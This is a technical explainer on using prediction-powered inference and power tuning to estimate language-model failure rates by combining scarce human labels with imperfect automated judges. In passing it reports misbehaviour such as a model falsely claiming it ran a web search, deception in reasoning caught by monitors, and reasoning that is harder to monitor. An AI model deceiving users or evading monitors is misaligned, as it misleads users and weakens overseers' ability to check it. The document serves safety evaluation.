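# Prediction-powered inference with imperfect automated graders of model failures

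## Estimating a failure rate from few human labels and many judge labels

Prediction-powered inference estimates an average from a small sample with trustworthy labels and a much larger one with imperfect machine-made labels. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in *Science* in 2023. In AI evaluation, its natural use is to measure how often a language model fails, for example by helping with something dangerous or telling a user that it ran a search when it did not. People can recognise such failures, but labelling them by hand is slow and expensive. A second language model can grade far more outputs but will get some wrong. The method measures the second model's average error on outputs that people have also labelled, then subtracts it from that model's average on the larger sample. The resulting estimate keeps some of the certainty of the larger sample.

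Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) estimated how often OpenAI's models misbehave in ChatGPT in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Their study covers about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and a grader built on GPT-5 Thinking supplied every misbehaviour label. They had validated the graders, but they warn that the measurements "may be imperfect". Some of the behaviours are very rare. For example, the grader found "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web, 35.2 times per 100,000 in GPT-5.4's real traffic. A team could read a thousand conversations by hand, but not 1.3 million.

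### The quantities involved

The evaluator fixes a model and a distribution of prompts, such as random draws from last month's user requests. Each output is either a failure or acceptable. The failure rate, θ, is the true share of failures among the model's outputs on that distribution. θ depends on the prompt distribution, which is why OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on its deliberately difficult test prompts do not represent average traffic.

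People read n outputs, the labelled set, and give each a human label Y, which is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The judge, a language model or a simpler classifier, gives its own label J to the same n outputs and to N others that no person reads, the judged set. N is usually much larger than n. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) use almost the same setup in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*. Taking Y as the truth is a convention. It assumes that people agree about each output or that a protocol agreed beforehand settles any disagreement, as Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) explain in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*.

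One table then fully describes a yes-or-no judge's accuracy. The counts below are for 10,000 outputs from a model with failure rate θ = 1%, graded by a judge that catches 60% of failures and wrongly flags 2% of acceptable outputs.

| | Judge flags it (J = 1) | Judge does not (J = 0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure (Y = 1) | θr: 60 | θ(1−r): 40 | θ: 100 |
| Acceptable (Y = 0) | (1−θ)a: 198 | (1−θ)(1−a): 9,702 | 1−θ: 9,900 |
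| Total | g: 258 | 1−g: 9,742 | 10,000 |

- Recall, r, is the share of true failures that the judge flags: 60 of 100, or 60%.
- The false-alarm rate, a, is the share of acceptable outputs that it flags: 198 of 9,900, or 2%.
- The flag rate, g = θr + (1−θ)a, is the share of all outputs that it flags: 2.58%.
- Precision, θr/g, is the share of flagged outputs that are true failures: 60 of 258, or about 23%.

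Recall is measured only on failures and the false-alarm rate only on acceptable outputs, so both can stay the same when failures become rarer. Precision falls, however. If the same judge, with the same r and a, graded a model that fails 10% of the time, 77% of its flags would be real failures, compared with only 3% at θ = 0.1%.

The top row of the table splits the failure rate in two:

θ = θr + θ(1−r)

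The first term is the rate of failures the judge flags (0.6% of outputs in the example), and the second is the rate of failures it misses (0.4%). The second is much harder to measure. People can measure the first by reading flagged outputs, nearly one in four of which is a failure. To measure the second, they have to read outputs the judge passed, and only 40 of those 9,742 are failures, or roughly one in 244.

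*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a large audit of the judges that score attacks on language models, collected human labels only for outputs that an automatic judge had already flagged, to avoid spending the budget on outputs that everyone agrees are harmless. These labels show how many flags are false, and the paper then multiplies reported attack success rates by the judge's precision to correct them. But flag rate times precision is θr, which counts only the failures that the judge flags. For the example judge, this correction would turn 2.58% into 0.6%, when the true rate is 1%, and labelling more flagged outputs would not recover the missing 0.4 percentage points.

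### What the raw flag rate measures

The simplest way to use a judge is to run it on everything and publish the share it flags. Fiedler (2026) writes in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that publishing raw judge outputs with no correction or confidence interval has become common practice.

For the example judge the published figure would be 2.58%, more than two and a half times the true rate. The gap is false alarms minus misses:

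g − θ = (1−θ)a − θ(1−r)

In every 10,000 outputs, the judge flags 198 acceptable ones and misses 40 failures, so its failure count is 198 − 40 = 158 too high. It wrongly flags only one acceptable output in fifty, but there are 99 acceptable outputs for every failure.

Adding more judge labels does not fix this. With a million of them, the flag rate is 2.58% ± 0.03 percentage points, which is a precise estimate of how often the judge flags outputs rather than how often the model fails.

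The raw rate can also err in the other direction. It overstates θ when θ is below a/(a + 1 − r) and understates it when θ is above that point. Lee and colleagues derive the equivalent crossing point for accuracy rather than failure rates. For the example judge, it is 0.02/0.42, or about 4.8%. If the model really failed 10% of the time, the judge would flag 7.8%, and if it never failed, the judge would still flag 2%. Fiedler says that the raw rate is unbiased only for a perfect judge, but it is also unbiased at the crossing point, where an imperfect judge's false alarms and missed failures cancel. An evaluator would have to know θ already to rely on this exception.

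Equivalently, the ratio of the raw rate to the true rate, g/θ, equals recall divided by precision, so the raw rate is right exactly when the two are equal. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, as cited by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), reports 81% precision and 84% recall for a monitor that reads the model's reasoning for signs of deception. If those figures hold on the traffic in question, the monitor's flag rate overstates the true rate by only about 4%. A raw rate can therefore be fine, but nobody can tell without an estimate of recall, which depends on the failures that the judge did not flag.

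A judge's errors also make differences between models look smaller. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Balanced Accuracy* that a judge multiplies the true difference between two models' failure rates by r − a, provided its error rates are the same for both. That factor is 0.58 for the example judge. False alarms shrink the relative difference further because they raise both models' flag rates. If a new model halves the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, the flag rate falls from 2.58% to 2.29%, an apparent improvement of about a tenth.

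OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and found that GPT-6 Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. The example judge's flag rate could not fall by half from 2.58%, because false alarms alone keep it at 2%. So either OpenAI's judge has a far lower false-alarm rate, or its error rates differ between the two models. The second explanation is plausible because the judge works from the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI also reports in its system card that the newer model's reasoning is harder to monitor. If the judge therefore has lower recall on the newer model, it would flag fewer cases even if the model misbehaved just as often.

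### Why agreement says little

When failures are rare, a judge's agreement with human labels (the share of outputs on which Y and J match) is close to useless, though people who defend a judge usually cite it.

The example judge agrees with people on 97.62% of outputs. A judge that never flags anything agrees on 99%, because it is wrong only on the failures. A judge that flags a random 1% of outputs agrees on 98.02%, and its flag rate matches θ. The example judge has the lowest agreement of the three, even though it is the only one that detects failures.

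Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) generalize this in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*. If the agreement is A, the disagreements make up 1 − A of all outputs. They may all be false alarms, which makes the flag rate too high by 1 − A, or all misses, which makes it too low by 1 − A (if there are at least that many failures to miss). So when θ is 1%, an agreement of 99% fits any flag rate from 0% to 2%. Dorner et al. also prove that no level of agreement short of perfect guarantees that a judge saves any human labels, and the random flagger is an example of a judge that saves none.

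Dorner and colleagues used Llama-3 70B, which answers 79% of questions correctly on the knowledge test MMLU, to grade the ten top-scoring models on that test. The ranking based on its labels was very different from the true ranking.

Published tables comparing human and judge labels support the same point. Collot and colleagues, at Meta, give counts for two judges on a set of 1,000 outputs, 8.3% of which contain violations. They also give counts for another, very cautious judge on a second set, where the rate is 20%. One set concerns safety violations and the other whether responses keep to a required format. *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on making audio-language models refuse harmful requests, compares its judge's labels with human labels on 500 outputs. The rates below follow from those counts.

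| Judge | Failure rate (human labels) | Flag rate | Recall | False-alarm rate | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example judge | 1.0% | 2.6% | 60% | 2.0% | 97.6% |
| Collot and colleagues, judge A | 8.3% | 19.6% | 76% | 14.5% | 84.7% |
| Collot and colleagues, judge B | 8.3% | 11.6% | 57% | 7.5% | 89.5% |
| Collot and colleagues, cautious judge | 20.0% | 4.0% | 20% | 0% | 84.0% |
| *SARSteer* | 37.2% | 45.2% | 98% | 13.7% | 90.8% |

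Judge A and the cautious judge have almost the same agreement, but one more than doubles the estimated failure rate and the other cuts it to a fifth.

The *SARSteer* judge looks the best of the real judges, and it may be the best for its own purpose. It missed only 3 of 186 unsafe outputs. In all 43 of its false alarms, the model refused and then explained why the request was dangerous or suggested something legal, and the judge flagged the output because of its topic. But the sample was stratified and more than a third of it was unsafe, which makes any judge with a high false-alarm rate look better than it would where failures are rare. If the same error rates carried over to a model that fails 1% of the time, this judge would flag 14.5% of outputs, and about one flag in fifteen would be a real failure.

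### Using the human labels alone

An evaluator who distrusts the judge can ignore it and estimate the failure rate θ as the fraction of the n human-labeled outputs that people marked as failures. If those outputs are a random sample, this estimate is unbiased and has variance θ(1−θ)/n. It is the baseline that any method using the judge has to improve on.

With a failure rate of θ = 1% and n = 1,000 human labels, the expected number of failures is ten and the standard error is 0.31 percentage points, nearly a third of the failure rate. For small θ, the relative error is about 1/√(nθ), so it depends on the expected number of failures, nθ, more than on the number of labels. Reducing the relative error to 10% at θ = 1% takes about 9,900 labels.

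The usual interval, the estimate plus or minus two standard errors, breaks down when the count is small. With no failures in the sample, the estimated variance is zero and the interval shrinks to the single point 0%, which is absurd after a few hundred labels. The standard remedy is the exact binomial bound, which statisticians call Clopper–Pearson after its inventors. Suppose people find k failures in n labels. The 95% upper bound U is the failure rate at which finding k or fewer would have a probability of just 5%:

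P(k or fewer failures in n labels, if θ = U) = 0.05

Any rate above U would make the observed count even less likely. For every true θ, U falls below θ with probability at most 5%, at any sample size. With 3 failures in 300 labels, the estimate is 1% and U is about 2.6%.

When k = 0 the equation has a simple solution. The chance of no failures in n labels is (1−θ)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is very nearly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is 2.996. So 300 labels without a failure support the claim that θ is below 1%, at 95% confidence. (That is a one-sided bound. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval allows 2.5% on each side and comes to about 3.7/n.)

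*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, dates the first discussion of this "rule of three" in the medical literature to 1975 and describes its use when a trial records no cases of a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* cautions that anyone who reads "zero events" should ask how thoroughly the investigators looked, and the same caution applies to model evaluations. The bound also applies only to the distribution the sample came from. When GPT-6 Astra made no attacks on servers that OpenAI had planted as bait, the company noted that this did not establish how the model would behave in real-world settings.

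Under this rule, an evaluator needs 299 labels with no failures to show that θ is below 1%. A model that fails 0.5% of the time, half that limit, would pass this test only 22% of the time.

The rates developers now publish are far lower than that. In the March 2026 system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of the model's outputs would not violate its harassment policy, a failure rate of 0.047%. Getting a 95% upper bound that low from human labels alone would take about 6,400 labels with no failures. The grader found calculator hacking at a rate of 35.2 per 100,000. A thousand human labels would most likely contain no cases of it, and the 95% upper bound would then be 0.3%, more than eight times the grader's rate.

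## How prediction-powered inference corrects the judge's bias

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) uses human labels to correct the judge's flag rate. The resulting estimate is unbiased and can be more precise than one based on the human labels alone.

### The estimator

The calculation has three steps.

1. Average the judge labels over the N outputs of the judged set. This is the raw flag rate.
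2. Average the gap J − Y over the n outputs of the labelled set. Angelopoulos and colleagues call this average the rectifier.
3. Subtract the rectifier from the flag rate.

As a formula, with a hat on θ to mark an estimate:

θ̂ = (average of J over the judged set) − (average of J − Y over the labelled set)

For a single output, J − Y is +1 if the judge raises a false alarm, −1 if it misses a failure and 0 if it is right. The rectifier is therefore the number of false alarms minus the number of misses, divided by n.

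Take the example judge again, with 60% recall and a 2% false-alarm rate on a model that fails 1% of the time. Suppose it flags 2,580 of the 100,000 outputs in the judged set, or 2.58%. People label another 1,000 outputs and find ten failures. The judge catches six of the ten, misses four, and wrongly flags 20 acceptable outputs. The rectifier is (20 − 4)/1,000, or 1.6 percentage points, and the corrected estimate is 2.58% − 1.6% = 0.98%. (These are roughly the average counts, so it is no surprise that the answer lands near 1%. A less typical sample would land further away.)

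### Why a bad judge does not bias the estimate

Write E for the expected value, the average over many repetitions of the whole procedure. Then:

E[θ̂] = E[J] − E[J − Y]

= E[J] − E[J] + E[Y] = θ

These two lines don't include the judge's recall or false-alarm rate. If a model fails 1% of the time and a judge labels every output backwards, the judge would flag 99% of the outputs. The rectifier would average 98 percentage points, and the estimate would still average 1%. If a judge flags everything, the flag rate is 100% and the rectifier is 100% minus the failure rate that people found, so subtracting the rectifier from the flag rate gives the human estimate.

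The proof needs two conditions. The labelled set and the judged set must be random samples from the same distribution, or the two E[J] terms do not cancel. The evaluator must also settle on the judge without looking at the labelled set. *Design-Based Inference with AI Predictions* (Chernozhukov, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the extreme case of a predictor fitted so closely to the labelled data that it reproduces every label. The rectifier is then zero, so it does not correct the predictions on other data. An evaluator who keeps rewriting the judge's prompt until it agrees with people on the labelled set creates a milder version of this problem. The usual remedy is cross-fitting, which means adjusting the judge on one part of the labelled set, measuring the rectifier on another, and then swapping the parts.

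### The variance and the 95% interval

An unbiased estimate can still be far off in any one sample. Its variance is:

Var(θ̂) = Var(J − Y)/n + Var(J)/N

The first term is the uncertainty in the rectifier and the second is the uncertainty in the flag rate. They add because the two sets are independent samples. Angelopoulos and colleagues estimate both variances from the data and give the 95% interval as:

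θ̂ ± 1.96 √( Var(J − Y)/n + Var(J)/N )

The factor 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, so this interval, too, is unreliable when the labelled set holds only a handful of failures.

For the sample above, combining the 1,000 human labels with 100,000 judge labels gives an interval of 0.98% ± 0.96 percentage points. The human labels alone give a narrower interval, 1% ± 0.62 percentage points.

To see why, it helps to write out the first variance for a judge that answers yes or no, as Chen, Lu and colleagues do in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026). In the notation used here, their result is:

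Var(J − Y) = θ(1−r) + (1−θ)a − (g − θ)²

The first two terms are misses and false alarms, which together make up the share of outputs on which the judge and people disagree. The last term, the square of the judge's bias, is usually tiny. The rectifier removes the average error, so the remaining error depends almost entirely on how many individual mistakes the judge makes, in either direction.

### A case where the judge helps and a case where it hurts

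The table compares a good judge on a model that fails often with the example judge on a model that fails rarely. In both cases, the evaluator has 1,000 human labels and 100,000 judge labels.

| | Frequent failures | Rare failures |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate, θ | 20% | 1% |
| Recall, r | 90% | 60% |
| False-alarm rate, a | 5% | 2% |
| Missed failures, share of all outputs | 2% | 0.4% |
| False alarms, share of all outputs | 4% | 1.98% |
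| Var(Y) | 0.16 | 0.0099 |
| Var(J − Y) | 0.0596 | 0.0236 |
| Standard error, human labels alone | 1.26 points | 0.31 points |
| Standard error, with the judge | 0.78 points | 0.49 points |
| Human labels alone for the same precision | about 2,610 | about 420 |

When failures are frequent, using the judge cuts the variance by more than 60%, so an estimate from 1,000 human labels is as precise as one from 2,610 without the judge. When failures are rare, using the judge more than doubles the variance, and the same 1,000 labels are only as useful as about 420 without it. In that case, the evaluator would get a more precise estimate by using the human labels alone.

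*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) states the general condition that, when the judged set is very large, the method beats human labels alone only if Var(J) is less than twice the covariance of Y and J. This is equivalent to Var(J − Y) being less than Var(Y). For yes-or-no labels and rare failures, Var(Y) is close to θ and Var(J − Y) is close to the disagreement rate, so the judge has to make fewer mistakes than there are failures. The example judge makes 238 mistakes per 10,000 outputs, which contain only 100 failures.

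Agreement with people is a poor guide to the judge's bias, but it does determine whether this method saves any labels. To save labels, the judge has to agree with people more often than a judge that never flags anything, and the example judge does not. A judge that never flags anything has an agreement rate of 1 − θ, so that is the relevant comparison, not a fixed standard such as 90%. This means correct flags must outnumber false alarms, so for rare failures the judge's precision has to be above about one half.

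Real judges fall on both sides of the line. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, ran eight automatic judges on responses that two Llama models gave to harmful requests under an automated attack. One of the researchers labelled 1,040 of these responses and counted 48 as harmful, or 4.6%. They report misses and false alarms for four of the judges, and the last two columns below are calculated from those counts.

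| Judge | Misses | False alarms | Flag rate | Var(J − Y) ÷ Var(Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 6.3% | 0.50 |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 3.2% | 0.58 |
| Matching of refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 6.5% | 0.73 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 5.6% | 1.75 |

Llama Guard 3 would halve the variance, while OpenAI Moderation would raise it by three quarters. Yet OpenAI Moderation has the flag rate closest to the true 4.6%, because its 35 misses nearly cancel its 45 false alarms. An evaluator who picked the judge with the most accurate flag rate would pick the worst one for prediction-powered inference. OpenAI Moderation has no category for misinformation, which accounts for 23 of its misses, and it flags refusals that mention bombs because it reads the response without the request.

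Refusal-phrase matching, a very crude judge that counts any response without a stock refusal as harmful, would still cut the variance by about a quarter. But these figures are for a failure rate of 4.6%. At θ = 1%, with the same recall and false-alarm rate, even Llama Guard 3 would make about 2.1 mistakes for every failure.

Mani, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Lunch*, also stress that an unbiased estimate can have a higher variance than one from human labels alone. The usual remedy is to multiply the judge's labels by a tuning weight, which the original method fixes at one. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026) still reports results with the weight at one for human-labelled data because, with 40 labels or fewer, choosing the weight from the data made the variance estimates too low.

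### Why more judge labels stop helping

Running a mediocre judge on more outputs is inexpensive, but it shrinks only the second term of the variance, Var(J)/N. The first term depends on n and on the judge's mistakes, so extra judge labels don't reduce it.

In the frequent-failure case, the standard error from 1,000 human labels alone is 1.26 percentage points. Adding the judge changes it as follows:

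| Judge labels, N | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.52 points |
| 10,000 | 0.88 points |
| 100,000 | 0.78 points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.77 points |

The last 900,000 labels make a difference of only a hundredth of a point. To get much below 0.77, the evaluator needs a better judge or more human labels.

The first row shows that too few judge labels can also make the estimate worse, even with a good judge. In this case, the method beats human labels alone only when N exceeds about 1,700. If the judged set were the same as the labelled set, the judge labels would cancel exactly and leave the average human label. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang make this point in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (2018) and insist on scoring far more outputs automatically than people label.

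### Earlier versions of the method

Statisticians were using expensive measurements to correct cheap ones decades before 2023. Bross showed in 1954 that misclassification can seriously bias conventional estimates. In 1970 Tenenbein proposed double sampling, in which a cheap, fallible device classifies a large sample and an expensive, accurate one classifies a small part of it. *Adjusting for Misclassification* (2013) recounts this history in a study of the annual survey that the US government uses to count farms. The agency in charge had until then assumed that its surveys contained no misclassification.

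Tenenbein's estimator uses the same data as prediction-powered inference but combines them differently. *Estimating Change in a Proportion by Combining Measurements* (Swensen, 1988) describes it for Norway's labour statistics, where administrative registers were the fallible measure and interviews were the accurate one. For a judge, the estimator multiplies the failure rate among flagged outputs in the labelled set by the flag rate, multiplies the failure rate among unflagged outputs in that set by the share of outputs not flagged, and adds the two products. In the sample above, that gives 6/26 × 2.58% + 4/974 × 97.42%, or about 1.00%.

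Swensen also gives the variance of this estimator for large samples. If N is much larger than n, the variance is θ(1−θ)(1−ρ²)/n, where ρ is the correlation between the two classifications. This never exceeds the variance from human labels alone. For the example judge, ρ² is about 0.13, so Tenenbein's estimator would lower the variance by about 13%, whereas plain prediction-powered inference raises it by 138%. They differ because plain prediction-powered inference counts each flag as a whole failure and corrects the total afterwards, while Tenenbein's estimator counts a flag as 6/26 of a failure from the start. The tuning weight that Angelopoulos and colleagues added in a follow-up paper has much the same effect.

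Mozer shows in *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (2026) that the plain version of prediction-powered inference is identical to the "difference estimator" that Cassel, Särndal and Wretman published in 1976 for survey sampling. Mozer writes that the newer literature does not fully acknowledge this. That is a little unfair to the 2023 paper, in which Angelopoulos and colleagues name the difference estimator as the source of their formula for a mean.

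The survey version usually estimates the average for one finite population, with a prediction for every member. The second variance term then disappears, because the average prediction is known exactly. An evaluator who wants the failure rate in last month's conversations, and has run the judge on all of them, can also drop the term. One who wants the failure rate on future conversations of the same kind has to keep it, because the conversations are then a sample from a wider distribution. When N is large, the two variances are nearly the same.

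People who run computer simulations know the idea as a control variate, and Mani and colleagues cite work on it from 1981. The estimator can also be written as:

θ̂ = (average human label) + (average J on the judged set − average J on the labelled set)

The bracket on the right has an expected value of zero, so adding it causes no bias. If the labelled set contains too many flagged outputs, it probably contains too many failures as well, and the bracket pulls the estimate back down. The loss when failures are rare occurs because most of the example judge's flags are then false alarms. An excess of flags in the labelled set is therefore weak evidence of an excess of failures, and the adjustment mostly adds noise.

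Augmented inverse-propensity weighting, which Robins and colleagues developed in the 1990s for missing data, is a more general form of this estimator. Here the missing data are the uncollected human labels. The method fills in a prediction for every output and, where a human label exists, adds the prediction's error, Y − J, divided by the probability that a person would label that output. If that probability is the same for every output, the result is the prediction-powered estimate, with the minor difference that the judge's average now includes the labelled set. Song and colleagues describe the 2023 estimator as this special case. The general form also allows an evaluator to label some outputs with higher probability than others.

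Chaganty and colleagues applied control variates to the evaluation of language systems five years before prediction-powered inference was named. As judges, they used automatic metrics such as ROUGE, which scores a text by its overlap with a reference answer. ROUGE scores correlated only 0.31 with human judgements on one question-answering system, and the method reduced the human annotation needed only modestly. It scaled the metric by its covariance with human judgement, so it is closer to the later, tuned version of prediction-powered inference than to the plain one.

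In their 2023 paper, Angelopoulos and colleagues extended this correction, which already existed for failure rates, to medians and other quantiles, regression coefficients, and any quantity that minimizes a convex loss. Their method treats the predictor as a black box and assumes nothing about its accuracy. They also provide intervals that do not rely on the normal approximation. They released software and tested the method on real scientific data. In the test most like a failure-rate estimate, they used a computer-vision model to help estimate the share of galaxies with spiral arms. Showing that the share exceeds 20% took 189 human labels with the model's help and 449 without. In every application they tested, the interval that treated the predictions as true missed the right answer.

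The method is still less familiar to people who use language models as judges than its age would suggest. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, searched the full text of the main computing society's digital library for "prediction-powered inference" and found ten results. The method originated in survey research and is now returning there under this new name. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) recommends adding a prediction average to a human survey and correcting it with the survey's residuals, which is the 1976 estimator with a language model supplying the predictions.

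## Choosing how much weight to give the judge

When most of a judge's flags are false alarms, plain prediction-powered inference adds more noise than it removes. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) multiplies the judge's labels by a weight, λ, chosen to minimize the variance, a method called power tuning. This works well with plenty of human labels, but with few of them the evaluator may not be able to estimate the right weight accurately enough to benefit.

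### The best weight

The tuned estimate is:

θ̂ = (average human label) + λ × (average J on the judged set − average J on the labelled set)

Setting λ = 1 gives the plain method, and λ = 0 ignores the judge. Any λ fixed in advance leaves the estimate unbiased, and its variance is:

Var(θ̂) = Var(Y)/n − 2λ Cov(Y, J)/n + λ² Var(J) (1/n + 1/N)

The second term is the benefit of a judge whose flags go together with failures, and the third is the noise that the judge's labels bring in. The benefit grows in proportion to λ and the noise in proportion to λ², so a small weight always helps if the covariance is positive, and a large enough one always hurts. Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives the best value:

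λ* = Cov(Y, J) / ((1 + n/N) Var(J))

Eyre and Madras (2024) point out in *Regression for the Mean* that, for a very large judged set, λ* is the slope from an ordinary regression of human labels on judge labels. For a yes-or-no judge, the slope is the failure rate among flagged outputs minus the failure rate among unflagged ones. For the example judge, that is 23.3% − 0.4%, so λ* is about 0.23 and each extra flag counts as about a quarter of a failure.

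Eyre and Madras argue against the common description of λ as a level of trust in the judge between 0 and 1. For example, a judge that labels every output backwards has a λ* of −1, and with that weight it is as useful as a perfect judge. The standard software for the method restricts λ to the range from 0 to 1, so it would discard this judge's labels.

On the earlier sample of 1,000 human labels and 100,000 judge labels, the estimated λ is 0.226, and the tuned estimate is 1.00% ± 0.57 percentage points. The margin was ± 0.62 points with the human labels alone and ± 0.96 points with the plain method.

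For a yes-or-no judge, this is nearly the same as Tenenbein's 1970 estimator. The two coincide if the evaluator computes Var(J) from the labelled set and Tenenbein's flag rate from both sets together. Angelopoulos and colleagues compute Var(J) from both sets, and this choice affects bias.

### The sample efficiency factor

Putting λ* back into the variance gives:

Var(θ̂) = Var(Y)/n × (1 − ρ²/(1 + n/N))

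Here ρ is the correlation between human and judge labels. When the judged set is very large, n/N approaches zero and the variance approaches 1 − ρ² times the variance of the estimate from human labels alone. The sample efficiency factor is the inverse, 1/(1 − ρ²). A factor of 2 means an evaluator without the judge would need twice as many human labels for the same precision.

Because this formula squares the correlation, mediocre judges help little. A correlation of 0.5 gives a factor of only 1.33. A factor of 2 requires a correlation of about 0.71, and a factor of 10 requires about 0.95.

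The table applies the formula to Wan and colleagues' four judges and to the example judge. The variances are relative to the variance from using human labels alone and assume a very large judged set.

| Judge | λ* | Variance, plain | Variance, tuned | Sample efficiency factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 2.7 |
| Matching of refusal phrases | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.51 | 2.0 |
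| HarmBench classifier | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 1.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.19 | 1.75 | 0.96 | 1.04 |
| Example judge | 0.23 | 2.38 | 0.87 | 1.15 |

Tuning the weight makes the two judges that had worsened the estimate slightly useful. It also changes which judge an evaluator should pick. Under the plain method, the HarmBench classifier beats refusal-phrase matching because it raises far fewer false alarms. With tuning, phrase matching does better, because a lower weight reduces the effect of its false alarms and it catches 41 of the 48 harmful responses, compared with the classifier's 27.

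Choosing the weight well also protects against a judged set that is too small. In the frequent-failure case with only 1,000 judge labels, the best weight is 0.40. It gives a standard error of 1.03 percentage points, compared with 1.52 for the plain method and 1.26 for human labels alone.

Arawjo simulated how much of the predicted saving people get in practice and suggests aiming for ρ² of at least 0.4. At that level, the judge multiplied the effective number of human labels by 1.57 on average and by 1.36 in the worst case. In theory, an unlimited judged set would give 1.67. Arawjo considers a judge not worth using if its ρ² is below 0.2, as it is for the example judge (0.13).

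### Why tuning can still do worse than human labels alone

Angelopoulos and colleagues write in their abstract that their intervals "always improve on classical intervals using only the labeled data". The argument is that an evaluator can always choose λ = 0, which gives the human estimate, so the best λ can't be worse.

But the evaluator doesn't know λ*, because it depends on the covariance between human and judge labels, which can only be estimated from the labelled set. Angelopoulos and colleagues plug in the sample covariance and prove that, as n grows without limit, the result is as good as if λ* were known. The proof is correct, but it doesn't cover small n, which is when people use this method.

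Their experiments were unlikely to reveal the problem. In the simulation of an average, they created predictions by adding noise to the true values, and even the noisiest had a correlation of 0.45 with the truth. The results on real data were also good. For example, on 1,596 satellite observations of Amazon deforestation, the plain method did worse than human labels alone once most of the data were labelled, and the tuned method did better than both.

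Mani and colleagues worked out what happens at small n. They assume a judged set so large that the judge's flag rate and variance are effectively known. They apply cross-fitting to λ, estimating it on one half of the labelled set and θ on the other, then swapping the halves and averaging the two results. For this version they derive the exact variance:

Var(θ̂) = Var(Y)/n − gain + loss + cross term

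- The gain is Cov(Y, J)²/(n Var(J)), the full saving that λ* would bring.
- The loss is E[(Ĉ − Cov(Y, J))²]/(n Var(J)), where Ĉ is the covariance estimated from n/2 labels. It is the price of getting λ wrong.
- The cross term arises because each half supplies the weight for the other, so the two results are not independent. For a yes-or-no judge it comes to 2λ*²(1 − 2g)²/n², where g is the flag rate and λ* is the value for an unlimited judged set.

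The gain shrinks in proportion to 1/n, while the loss and the cross term shrink roughly in proportion to 1/n². With enough labels, the gain therefore outweighs both, unless the correlation is exactly zero. The evaluator would do better to ignore the judge if the expected squared error of the estimated covariance is larger than the squared covariance itself, which is what "no free lunch" in the paper's title refers to.

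For normally distributed data, tuning without splitting the labels beats human labels alone only if the absolute correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.24 for 20 labels and 0.10 for 100. With cross-fitting, the threshold is 1/√(n/2 − 2), or 0.35 and 0.14. These thresholds are low. A useless judge also seems to add little variance. If its labels are independent of the truth, cross-fitting multiplies the variance by 1 + 2/(n − 2), an increase of 11% at 20 labels and 2% at 100.

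The Gaussian rule is unreliable for rare failures, though. It implies that the example judge, with a correlation of 0.36, starts to help at about 20 labels under cross-fitting, but the exact formula for yes-or-no labels gives about 410. The table shows the variance relative to using human labels alone for the two cases from the previous section.

| Human labels, n | Frequent failures (θ = 20%) | Rare failures (θ = 1%) |
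|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.39 | 1.41 |
| 200 | 0.36 | 1.14 |
| 500 | 0.34 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.33 | 0.92 |
| No limit | 0.33 | 0.87 |

When failures are common, tuning the judge's weight helps once there are about a dozen labels. When failures are rare, tuning with 100 labels and an informative judge gives a variance 41% higher than using no judge, compared with 2% higher with a judge that flags at random.

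This happens because the covariance depends almost entirely on failures that the judge flags, and in the example these make up only six in 1,000 outputs. With 100 labels, each half has 50, and about three-quarters of halves contain no such failure, so the estimated λ is zero or slightly negative. If a half does contain one, the estimate jumps to around 0.8, more than three times the proper value. Even with 1,000 labels, errors in λ remove about 40% of the gain.

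### Biased estimates and narrow intervals

Most people who use power tuning estimate λ and θ from the same labelled set, as the original paper does, instead of splitting the labels. Mani and colleagues found two problems with this.

The first is bias. For a yes-or-no judge and a very large judged set, their formula reduces to:

Bias = −λ*(1 − 2g)/n

If the judge flags fewer than half of all outputs, the estimate is too low on average, which is the wrong direction to err in for a safety evaluation. When the labelled set happens to contain too many flags, the correction is downward and λ tends to be too high, so downward corrections get more weight than upward ones. For the example judge, the bias is only 0.02 percentage points with 1,000 labels, but with 100 it is 0.22, or about a fifth of the true failure rate.

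Tenenbein's version largely avoids this bias because it estimates separate failure rates for flagged and unflagged outputs, and each estimate is unbiased as long as the labelled set contains at least one output of each kind. So the bias here comes from computing Var(J) from the larger pool of data, even though doing so looks like an improvement.

The second fault concerns the interval. The usual variance formula treats the estimated λ as if it were a known constant. With a very large judged set it then becomes:

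Estimated variance = (V̂ − Ĉ²/Var(J))/n

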